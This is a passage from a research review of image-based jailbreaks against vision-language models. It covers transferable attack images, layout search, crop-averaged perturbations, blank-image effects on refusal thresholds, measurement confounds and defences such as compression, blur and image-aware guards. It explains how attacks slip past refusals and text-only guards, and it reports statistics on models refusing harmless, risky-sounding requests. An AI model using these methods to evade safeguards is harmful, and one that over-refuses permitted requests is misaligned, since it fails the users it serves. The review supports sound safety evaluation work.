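An attacker may not need a surrogate to get similar results on open models. FigStep, which only writes the request in an image, averaged 66.5% on the same SafeBench requests. UltraBreak's advantage is that it uses a single image for every request.

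### Does UltraBreak contradict the earlier failure?

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. UltraBreak's tests also found that ordinary optimised images transfer poorly to other models. UMK, an earlier attack that optimises an image and text together, had a 97.8% success rate on the surrogate but averaged 20.0% on the other models, half the rate of unaltered requests. On AdvBench, UltraBreak's unrestricted image raised the success rate by only about 4 percentage points over the reworded text without an image.

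Different judging criteria are unlikely to explain UltraBreak's success, because both teams required harmful content and didn't count nonsense, unlike Niu and colleagues. The text sent with the image is a more serious difference. Schaeffer and colleagues sent only the plain request, while Cui, Li and colleagues also told the model to begin its answer in a particular way. An image might transfer only when the text already makes the model less likely to refuse, and Cui, Li and colleagues didn't test their image with plain requests. The target models also differ, and nobody has reported testing UltraBreak on the models on which the earlier attack failed.

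Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist. UltraBreak shows that a restricted search can find images that transfer between small open models from different developers. It provides weak evidence of transfer to small commercial models and no evidence of transfer to large ones.

### Searching for a layout

If readable marks transfer better than noise, an attacker could build the whole image from readable parts and use the surrogate only to arrange them. *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2026) does this in two stages. The first, INFER, is a fixed template in which the typed text refers to writing in the image, which refers to further writing. The second, INFER+, adds written rules for the answer and repeats the picture and text in a branching pattern. A random search selects the rules,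 the font and the shape of the pattern.

The search tries to make the surrogate unsure how to begin its answer. It measures this by the entropy of the first token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v. If the model starts with one token 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, H is about 0.20. If the two are equally likely, H is 0.69. The software changes a few settings at random, keeps them if the average entropy over a set of requests rises, and stops after a run of failures. Entropy is an indirect goal, since a model torn between two ways of refusing also has a high score. In the researchers' tests, though, layouts with higher entropy tended to have a higher ASR.

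The image transformations were found by searching on Qwen2-VL and then tested on three commercial models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Benchmark's own images (%) | INFER (%) | INFER+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.59 | 54.19 | 82.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.00 | 57.81 | 76.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.80 | 74.83 | 78.79 |

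These rates are far higher than UltraBreak's, but the search may contribute little to them. INFER uses no search and already accounts for most of the success. INFER+ combines two inputs, the INFER template and the new layout, and apparently succeeds if either works. If every request to GPT-4.1 mini had a 54.19% chance of success, sending the INFER template twice would reach 79%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the extra attempt could still explain much of INFER+'s gain over INFER.

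The ablation on open models leads to a similar conclusion. Searching raised the ASR by only 2 to 3 points over random layouts on four of the five models, even though the search and the test used the same model. On the fifth, Qwen3-VL, searching raised the ASR from an average of 62.7% with random layouts to 74.5%. Layouts found by searching on Qwen2-VL did just as well on Qwen3-VL, at 75.5%, but those from the other three surrogates reached 58.3%, 63.8% and 65.4%, about the same as random ones. The learned layouts therefore showed clear transfer only within the Qwen family, while the template worked on almost every model.

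### Looking for a region instead of a point

Other researchers have changed only the pixels but tried to make the changes less specific to the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's loss rises by ½κd² when an image moves a distance d from the best one found, and the target has the same loss surface shifted by a distance s. The surrogate's best image then has an excess loss of ½κs² on the target. If s is 1, the excess loss is 5 for a sharp valley with κ = 10 and only 0.05 for a flat one with κ = 0.1. An image in a flat region can therefore still work on the target when the same mismatch between models would make an image in a sharp valley fail.

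*FORCE* (2025) attributes the poor transfer of visual jailbreaks to such sharp regions. To improve transfer, it explores a wider range of features in the model's early layers and weakens the frequencies in the pixel change that carry little meaning but strongly influence the surrogate.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, search along a path instead. They first make two different jailbreak images, x₁ and x₂, for the same request on Qwen3-VL-8B. They then join them with a curve whose bend depends on a third image, c:

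$$\phi(u) = (1-u)^2x_1 + 2u(1-u)\,c + u^2x_2, \qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

The software picks random values of u and adjusts c until images all along the curve have a low loss. In one test, 12 of 21 images sampled from a straight blend of the two endpoints worked, with failures near the middle, while all 21 from the optimised curve worked. This suggests that successful images on this model can belong to a connected region, though the path doesn't show how wide that region is.

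To steer the curve towards other models, the researchers train two small classifiers for each target. One predicts from an image whether the target will answer, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. Both learn from the target's observed behaviour. The full objective is

$$\min_c\ \mathbb{E}_u\big[\alpha L_{\text{surrogate}}(\phi(u)) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{classifiers}}(\phi(u))\big]$$

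where α sets the balance between the surrogate's loss and the classifiers' predictions. An attacker therefore has to query the target to collect training examples, so the method combines transfer with output-only access.

The researchers compared it with FORCE on MM-SafetyBench, using Qwen3-VL as the surrogate for both.

| Method | InternVL3.5-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FORCE | 66.14 | 74.62 |
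| Jailbreak Connectivity | 70.01 | 78.56 |
| Without the harmful-answer classifier | 54.85 | 54.04 |
| Without the will-it-answer classifier | 39.32 | 55.62 |
| Without the path | 27.68 | 35.04 |

Plain-text requests succeeded about 5% of the time on both models, so optimised jailbreak images can now transfer well between some open models. FORCE, which uses no classifiers trained on the targets' answers, came within 4 points of the full method and beat the versions of it that lacked one classifier. Recent progress may therefore come more from flatter solutions than from knowledge of the target.

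The path's contribution is harder to interpret. Removing it also cut the ASR on the surrogate from 74.6% to 28.7%, even though the method starts from two images that already work on that model. If the method tries several images from the path for each request, the extra attempts could explain part of the difference.

In September and October 2026, the researchers tested the method on two commercial models. Its success rate was 41.94% on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.25% and 19.71% for FigStep. Its rates are the highest for optimised jailbreak images on large commercial models among the studies described here. The researchers didn't report how often the two models complied with the same requests paired with an ordinary image, so the increase over that baseline is unknown. On GPT-5.6, success ranged from 19% for political lobbying to 61% for privacy violations.

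### Why misperception attacks transfer more easily

Attacks that only change what a model describes have had much higher success on commercial models, and for longer. In M-Attack, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, alter one photograph so that models describe another. At each step, the software takes a random crop from each photograph, enlarges both crops to full size and adjusts the first photograph's pixels to increase

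$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(\mathrm{crop}(x+\delta)\big),\ f_j\big(\mathrm{crop}(x_{\text{other}})\big)\Big)$$

Here f_j is one of m = 3 open CLIP encoders and δ is the pixel change, which the researchers limited to 16/255. Each crop on its own must resemble the other photograph, so the search adds recognisable details to many parts of the image.

The attack succeeded on 95% of 100 photographs with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without cropping, the altered photograph matched the other photograph most closely, as measured by the surrogates, but fooled the commercial models least often. UltraBreak's unrestricted image showed the same pattern, and random changes during the search reduced overfitting in both.

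Cropping also makes the search erratic, because a small shift changes which pixels the encoder groups into a patch. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from two crops have almost nothing in common once the crops share less than 80% of their combined area. Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from K crops at every step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the crops' random parts, the variance of the average is at most

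$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging ten crops removes 90% of the variance when ρ = 0 and 72% when ρ = 0.2. The new version also aims at several pictures similar to the second photograph, to keep the target more stable. Together, the changes raised success from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Newer models are not consistently harder to fool, since Claude was the hardest of the 2025 targets but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the easiest of these three.

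The most likely reason misperception attacks transfer better is that vision encoders learn similar features. Developers train them on different pictures, but all of them have to recognise a dog or a bus, and an image change that adds dog-like details can exploit that shared ability. A misperception attack needs nothing more, but in a jailbreak the change also has to pass through the projector, shift the point at which one particular language model refuses, and lead to a harmful answer. That point need not be in the same part of the internal space of two companies' models. M-Attack also worked on 94% of photographs with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning takes place in text, after the vision component has misread the picture.

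However, the success criteria exaggerate the difference. M-Attack counts a description as a success if another model rates it at least slightly similar (a threshold of 0.3) to the description of the second photograph. Requiring all of a picture's main keywords to appear cut success on GPT-4o from 95% to 13%. M-Attack also makes a new image for each pair of photographs, while UltraBreak uses one image for every request, which is harder. Jailbreak Connectivity makes a separate image for each request and got better results than UltraBreak on commercial models, although it also learned from the targets' answers. A fair comparison would prepare both kinds of attack on the same surrogates, with a separate image for each case, and test them on the same targets.

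## How much of the rise in success comes from the image change?

Some studies, such as the Jailbreak Connectivity test on GPT-5.6, give no success rate for ordinary images, so their results don't show how much the altered images contributed. A higher attack success rate (ASR) can also come from including any image at all, rewording the prompt, making more attempts or using a lenient judge.

| Possible cause of a higher ASR | Control that tests it |
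|---|---|
| The change to the image | The same text with the unaltered image, or with an image that differs in one property |
| The presence of any image | The same text with a blank image or an unrelated photograph |
| New wording | The new text without an image |
| Extra attempts | The same number of attempts with the unaltered input |
| A lenient judge | A second judge, and people who check answers from both conditions |

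Let A(t, v) be the ASR with text t and image v. If an attack changes the text from t to t′ and attaches an altered image x′, the total rise splits into three parts:

$$A(t',x')-A(t,\varnothing)=\underbrace{A(t',x')-A(t',b)}_{\text{image change}}+\underbrace{A(t',b)-A(t',\varnothing)}_{\text{presence of an image}}+\underbrace{A(t',\varnothing)-A(t,\varnothing)}_{\text{wording}}$$

Here b is a blank image and ∅ means no image. Adding the image raised UltraBreak's success rate on GLM-4.1V by 58 points, but this gain combines the first two parts because the researchers didn't test a blank image.

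How much of the rise each change accounts for can depend on which one the researchers add first. In MML, mirroring the writing helped much less once the fictional story was in place. Typographic attacks also need an adjusted text-only comparison. FigStep's typed text doesn't contain the request, so the tester has to add it before sending the text without the picture.

### Sensitivity and threshold

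A fall in refusals can mean that a model has become worse at recognising harmful requests, or less likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two by comparing how often the model refuses harmful requests with how often it refuses harmless ones.

Suppose the model gives every request an internal score for how risky it seems, and refuses if the score passes a fixed point. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve and those of harmful requests form another of the same width. The model's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Its refusal threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves up to the point where refusals begin. If H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

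$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower c means more refusals.

In the blank-image study, Zhang and colleagues applied these formulas to LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, one of two LLaVA versions released with the VLGuard benchmark.

| Input | Harmful refused, H (%) | Harmless refused, F (%) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
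|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8 | 20.9 | 0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Text and blank image | 29.3 | 4.8 | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

Sensitivity (d′) stayed almost the same while the threshold for refusing rose by 0.85. The researchers report this shift as −0.85 because they use positive numbers for shifts toward more refusals. If refusals of harmless requests had stayed at 20.9%, the same fall in refusals of harmful requests would have lowered d′ from 1.11 to about 0.27, leaving the model almost unable to tell the two kinds of request apart. A test that used only harmful requests could not distinguish a higher threshold from a loss of sensitivity.

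Wording can also change the threshold, c. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it rose in all 13 models. Sensitivity changed by a smaller amount, and the changes were less consistent. The three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open models. Attackers usually control the user's message and not the system prompt, but an attack that adds new instructions could plausibly reduce refusals in the same way, even if its image had no effect.

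### What a blank image does

Zhang and colleagues used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, none of which mentions an image. They sent each request as text alone and again with a plain white image of 1024 × 768 pixels. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for 22 settings in total. In 17 settings, the blank image shifted the threshold by an amount whose 95% interval excluded zero. Of these, ten became stricter and seven looser. The table shows ten of the 22 settings.

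| Setting | Harmful refused, text / blank (%) | Harmless refused, text / blank (%) | Threshold shift | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 / 89.2 | 5.8 / 23.0 | +0.76 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1 / 96.8 | 40.0 / 74.1 | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9 / 92.5 | 4.5 / 15.6 | +0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9 / 98.5 | 50.3 / 77.6 | +0.52 | −0.47 |
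| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | 87.2 / 95.4 | 56.8 / 71.9 | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 99.2 / 99.1 | 87.4 / 83.9 | −0.11 (not clear) | +0.09 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 / 23.8 | 3.6 / 4.2 | −0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5 / 93.4 | 50.8 / 27.8 | −0.54 | +0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8 / 29.3 | 20.9 / 4.8 | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7 / 71.0 | 22.9 / 3.0 | −0.95 | +0.36 |

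Closely related models moved in opposite directions. The Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the Thinking edition became looser. The Mixed and Clean versions of LLaVA also moved in opposite directions. The researchers don't know what determines the direction.

In 14 settings, the blank image clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmless and harmful requests, and the two rates always moved in the same direction, as they would if the image shifted the model's threshold for refusing. But sensitivity, the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, also changed clearly in 11 settings, falling in eight and rising in three. The threshold account fits Pixtral poorly because its refusals of harmful requests halved while its refusals of harmless ones barely moved, so the image mainly reduced its sensitivity.

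The shifts don't depend much on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of about 86,000 answers. Sixteen shifts were clear under both judges, and all of them went in the same direction under each.

The content of the image hardly mattered either. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from one ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with those from the blank image. Changing the size or number of blank images never reversed a clear shift. The researchers also tried neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image, to check whether the longer input was responsible. In 11 of the 15 settings where they could make this comparison, the filler had a much smaller or opposite effect. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so length could explain those shifts. On Gemma-3-12B, for example, the filler moved the threshold by +0.85 and the image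 moved it by +0.65.

These results suggest that text alone is a misleading baseline for attack images. Suppose an attack image lowers LLaVA-Clean's refusal rate on harmful requests from the text-only 61.8% to 25%. That is a fall of 36.8 points, but a blank image already accounts for 32.5 of them. On Gemma-3-12B, a text-only baseline would instead understate the attack's effect. An attack image that left the refusal rate at the text-only 76.9% would seem useless, even though it had cancelled the 15.6 points that a blank image adds.

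The study measured refusals but did not check whether the answers were harmful, so the researchers treat a fall in refusals as an upper limit on the attacker's gain. It tested only open models.

### Where the image acts inside the model

The researchers ran four tests to find out how an image with no content could affect refusals. The first looked at 19 settings where the image came after the request. These language models process text from left to right, so an image in that position can't change how the model represents the request itself. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the settings. In those 14, the image must take effect later, at the end of the input or while the model writes its answer.

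For the second test, they left the image's tokens in the input but prevented every position after the image from using them. The table gives refusal rates for the five models they tested.

| Model and requests | Text only (%) | Blank image (%) | Blank image, blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
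| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking moved every rate back towards its text-only level, though Kimi-VL's change could be due to chance. Blocking also had some effect of its own, as MiMo-VL refused 42.6% of harmless requests with text alone and 52.7% with the blocked image. The block itself may cause this, or the unused image tokens may cause it by pushing later tokens to new positions.

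The third test used a direction in the model's internal state that separates text requests it refuses from those it answers. The researchers measured each request's position along this direction just before the answer began. These positions predicted 81% of the image's effect on refusals of harmless requests in LLaVA-Clean and 56% in Qwen3-VL-8B. For MiMo-VL, they predicted a fall in these refusals about twice as large as the real one. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA-Mixed, the positions hardly changed, although refusals rose by 19 and 15 points respectively.

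Finally, they calculated the average change that a blank image makes to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state at the last input token. Adding that change while the model processed 100 harmless text requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it when the same requests included an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. This is good evidence that the internal change helps cause the extra refusals, since adding it without an image produced about half of the image's effect. But the experiment covered only one model and only harmless requests.

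### Does refusal depend on the text or the image?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They sent 472 harmful requests to ten open models under eight conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful scene and an image of the request in handwriting. Five of the models refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition.

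The two studies' measurements agree closely where they overlap. With a blank image added, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 97.0% to 98.5% in Li and colleagues' study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the blank-image study.

The studies reach different conclusions because they tested different requests. Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, and chose harmless ones that models almost always answer. These requests are far from the refusal threshold, so moving it changes few outcomes. Moving the threshold by 0.45 standard deviations lowers a refusal rate of 99% to 97%, but a rate of 50% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues chose harmless requests that sound risky. Qwen3-VL-8B refused half of them as plain text, and adding a blank image raised its refusal rate by 27 percentage points.

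Even on easy, harmless questions, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 37.1% when Li and colleagues attached an unrelated, ordinary photograph.

In all 22 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the gap in refusals between harmful and harmless text was larger than any change the blank image made. They call the earlier conclusion incorrect, which is too strong if "primarily" only means that the text matters more. But the image's effect is too large to leave out of a safety test, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies to requests that most models refuse.

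### Which property of an attack image matters?

Comparing an attack image with a blank one can't reveal which of its features raise jailbreak success. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared several published attacks on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Their two controls were the request alone and the request with an unrelated harmless photograph. VisCo, in the last column, surrounds the request with an invented conversation about a generated picture.

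| Model | Text only (%) | Harmless photo (%) | FigStep (%) | MML, mirrored (%) | CS-DJ (%) | VisCo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 81 | 28.4 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13 | 90 | 29 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7 | 4.8 | 29 | 96 | 60 | 57 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 | 73 | 78 | 84 | 67 |

On GPT-4o, a CS-DJ composite raised the ASR to 28.4%, while a harmless photograph left it at zero, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the attack's success on these models. The wording could still explain part of it, because the attacks come with their own text and the controls used the bare request. Testing the composite's accompanying text with a blank image would have been a useful extra condition.

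To isolate the image's effect, the researchers kept the text fixed and varied parts of the image. They measured the image's pixel variety, file size after JPEG compression, number and origin of tiles, and CLIP similarity to the request. They attributed a difference to one property only if no other measured property changed with it. Five of their 13 main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but they attributed only one to a single property.

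That comparison used CS-DJ composites in which nine of the twelve tiles showed computer-generated scenes. One version used scenes made for the request, and the other used scenes swapped in from other requests. The swap lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR by 11.9 percentage points. Most of the swapped scenes showed a different category of harm, which might have made the model more likely to refuse, but swapping scenes only within a category still lowered the ASR by 8.9 points.

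No other model showed a clear effect. The estimated changes were −2 points on GPT-4o, −3 on GLM-4.1V and −6 on Gemma. On 119 SafeBench requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR fell by 6 points, too small a change to confirm with so few requests. It is also unclear whether relevant scenes help the attack or scenes of a different harm hinder it. Composites with harmless generated scenes would help settle this, but the researchers have not tested them.

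A difference in layout coincided with a larger gap. On Gemma-3-4B, the standard CS-DJ composite, which puts white space around its photographs, had an ASR of 60%. A version that forced photographs from the same collection into square tiles had an ASR of 41%. White pixels made up 84% of the standard composite and 33% of the tiled one. The 19-point gap doesn't prove that white borders help, since the two versions also resized the photographs differently and the researchers sampled only one answer per request. But two teams implementing the same attack could get quite different success rates because of details neither would think to report.

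### A withdrawn claim and a misleading zero

Chen and colleagues also dropped a result that had seemed to show that complicated images weaken refusals, because only the twelve-tile image contained the written questions. The ASR on GPT-4o rose from 0.3% with one tile to 4.8% with four and 30.7% with twelve, but their software added the tiles in a fixed order, with the three question tiles last. A second version of the experiment, which kept the overall image size fixed, had the same flaw.

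In a replacement test, every image had twelve tiles. Three showed the written questions, the other nine showed photographs, and only the number of different photographs varied. With one, three and nine different photographs, the ASR was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4% on Gemma-3-4B, and 18.5%, 20.8% and 22.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Neither model showed a significant change. The test kept the number of tiles constant, so the effect of that number remains unknown.

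Claude's ASR was 0% when the nine tiles contained random noise. The logs showed that Anthropic's service had returned an error or an empty reply to all 313 requests, which the test software had recorded as "I'm sorry," so none of these were refusals by the model. The service also intercepted 41.5% of requests with relevant scenes and 4.2% of those with unrelated photographs. Counting the intercepted requests as failures gives ASRs of 22% for relevant scenes and 32% for unrelated photographs, while excluding them gives 38% and 33%, which reverses the ranking. Neither calculation measures the model fairly, because the service didn't intercept requests at random.

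### Judges and repeated answers

The main judge in this study was GPT-4o mini with the StrongREJECT scoring rules. The researchers compared it with a second model trained for the same task, using FigStep images on Gemma-3-4B. The two judges' attack success rates differed by about 0.02 for the original image and 0.18 for a version surrounded by random photographs. If the same judge gave the higher rate in both cases, the choice of judge alone changes the measured uplift by about 0.16.

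A person also labelled 250 answers, many of them chosen because they were close to the threshold for success, and agreed with the main judge on 80%. After weighting the labels to represent the full set of answers, the researchers estimated that human judgment would raise the ASR for the original image by 7.2 points and lower it for the version with random photographs by 3.4 points. That would reduce the uplift from about 34 points to about 24.

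Using a different judge also left the direction of the isolated effect on Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged, but increased its size from 11.9 points to 20.8. Judges agree more easily on whether a model refused, which is what the blank-image study measured, than on whether its answer was specific and convincing enough to count as harmful.

Chance variation between answers can also look like an effect of the image change. When the researchers sent Gemma the same input twice, the two answers received different verdicts 10% to 12% of the time. With one answer per request, shrinking the FigStep text to a quarter of the image seemed to raise the ASR by a statistically significant 7 points. With three answers per request, the estimate fell to 1.2 points and was no longer significant.

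### Why might image changes weaken refusals?

One explanation is that altered images are unfamiliar, so the model's safety training doesn't cover them well. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) supports this with tests that changed only the structure of the input. On three open models, moving the image away from its usual position made harmful answers more likely, while swapping a picture of firearms for one of flowers made almost no difference. The shuffling results on GPT-5 also fit this explanation. But unfamiliarity alone can't explain the blank-image results, because the same white rectangle made models stricter in ten settings.

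CS-DJ favours distraction as the explanation, the idea that a crowded picture overloads the model. The controlled tests give this little support. More varied photographs did not raise the ASR, and on Gemma-3-4B some of the least informative tiles worked best. With the same written questions in place, the ASR was 73% with noise, 58% with flat colours and 41% with sharp photographs. Blurring the photographs raised it to 55%. Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the tiles with the written questions a larger share of its attention than their area would predict, but that share hardly changed when swapping the scenes lowered the ASR.

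The third explanation is that images weaken the internal signal that leads to refusal. MMALIGNER found that unsafe requests with images often don't reach the point where refusal begins, and Shayegani and colleagues found that their successful inputs had moved away from the refusal direction. Li and colleagues add evidence that refusal depends mainly on a mechanism for text. They found 48 to 130 neurons per model that contribute to refusing text. Disabling these neurons cut refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 points on average, across conditions with and without images. Disabling the few neurons they found for harmful images changed refusals by only about one point.

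However, images don't always weaken the signal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B, both safe and unsafe images moved the internal state towards refusal. The two kinds were hard to tell apart along that direction until the researchers subtracted the average effect of plain coloured images. After that, unsafe images moved the state towards refusal and safe ones moved it away.

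These findings suggest a revised version of the third explanation, in which attaching any image adds a roughly constant amount to the refusal signal, positive in some models and negative in others, and the content of an attack image has a further effect. This would explain why a blank image and a photograph shift the threshold by similar amounts, and why harmless and harmful requests usually move together. But two of the five models in the blank-image study showed no change in the signal, and nobody has explained why the constant differs between models. The explanation also covers only refusals, and an attack image still has to convey the request well enough for the model to give a harmful answer.

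### What a claim of uplift needs

A study that credits an image change with a higher success rate should report at least the following:

- The ASR for the original request as text, the attack's text without an image, the same text with a blank or ordinary image, and the same text with the altered image. If the picture contains the request, the controls have to include it as typed text.
- The number of attempts per request, which must be the same in every condition, and how much the answers vary when the input stays the same.
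- The exact model, the test date, the system prompt and any filters, with errors and intercepted requests counted separately from refusals.
- The judge and its threshold for success, with a second judge or a human check of answers from both the baseline and the attack.
- Refusal rates on harmless requests, if the study claims that the image makes the model worse at recognising harm.
- Results on requests that played no part in choosing the image change.
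- The number of requests and an interval for the uplift itself. With 313 requests, Chen and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 6 to 10 points, depending on the model, and they estimate that a repeat would need 830 requests to detect a 6-point effect 80% of the time.

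## Which defences reduce the effect?

A fair test of a defence measures how many harmless requests it blocks and how much it reduces the model's accuracy, as well as how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR). For example, a filter that blocks every image lowers the ASR to zero but makes the product useless. Developers can apply a defence to the image before it reaches the model, the model's training, its internal computation while it answers, the finished answer, or the account that sends the requests.

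### Compression and blur

The easiest defence to apply is to edit the uploaded image to try to destroy the attacker's changes. In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu tested this in April 2026 on Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023. They used the model's weights to make two kinds of attack image. The first makes harmful text more probable. The second also reduces the attention the model gives to the tokens at the start of its input, such as its system instructions. They then applied the defensive edits to the images and sent them with 100 harmful requests.

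| Edit to the attack image | Ordinary optimised image (%) | Attention-based image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 92 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5 | 6 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Blur over 3 × 3 pixels | 8 | 9 |
| Blur over 5 × 5 pixels | 2 | 3 |
| Shrunk to 90%, then enlarged again | 7 | 10 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.02 | 67 | 91 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 5 | 19 |
| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 6 | 85 |
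| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 6 | 16 |

People would hardly notice JPEG compression at quality 90, yet it cut the stronger attack's success rate from 92% to 6%. Blur is the simplest way to see why. Suppose the attacker adds a checkerboard pattern that raises one pixel's brightness by 16 steps and lowers the next by 16. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours combines five changes in one direction with four in the other, leaving a change of less than 2 steps. The same blur leaves the eight inner columns of a ten-pixel-wide black pen stroke completely black, so the writing stays legible.

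JPEG compression has a similar effect. It represents each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, then rounds each pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of a step size set for that pattern. In the standard brightness table at quality 90, the step is about 3 for the coarsest pattern and 20 for the finest. At a strength of 8, the finest pattern is therefore rounded to zero, while the coarsest changes little.

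Random noise leaves the attacker's pattern in place and adds something unrelated on top. If all d colour values affect the loss equally, the attacker's change of ε per value outweighs the typical effect of noise with standard deviation σ by a factor of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{d}$$

For a 448 × 448 image with a limit of 16/255 and σ = 0.02, the factor is about 2,400. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, and it clearly fails for stronger noise, since σ = 0.05 cut the success rate to 19%.

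Li and colleagues don't give the success rate with an ordinary picture in this test, so that rate may also be close to 6%. They also didn't measure how the edits affect accuracy. Any edit that removes fine detail can make small print unreadable, which matters if people use the model to read receipts. The edits should also do little against typographic images, crowded composites or generated scenes, because those images convey their meaning through large shapes.

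### Diffusion-based purification

A more elaborate defence redraws the picture. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise from pictures step by step. For purification, the developer first adds noise on purpose:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\;x + \sqrt{1-a}\;z$$

Here z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), a = 0.9 gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A pixel change of 16/255 becomes about 0.12, well below the noise, while the gap between black letters and white paper is 1.9, six times the noise. The diffusion model can restore the letters, but it is unlikely to restore a pattern that natural pictures rarely contain.

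The denoising step is essential, because mild noise alone left both attacks in the table intact. Too little noise may let the attack through, and too much causes the denoiser to change details, such as the digits on an invoice. Purification also takes many passes through a second neural network for every upload. Li and colleagues didn't test purification, and the other defence studies described here don't measure its effect on jailbreak images. It would offer little protection against requests written in the image, since a good purifier keeps text readable.

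### Screening the request

A guard is a separate model that classifies a request and blocks it if it is harmful, before the main model answers. Its ability to stop an image attack depends first on whether it receives the image. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 harmful requests to three guards, once as typed text and once as plain writing in an image.

| Guard | Accepts images | Blocked as text | Blocked as picture |
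|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Yes | 99 | 99 |

With the picture version, a text-only guard receives only a harmless sentence that directs the model to the image. It therefore blocks none of the pictures, harmful or harmless. On Pixtral-12B, which often complies with these requests, the picture version succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

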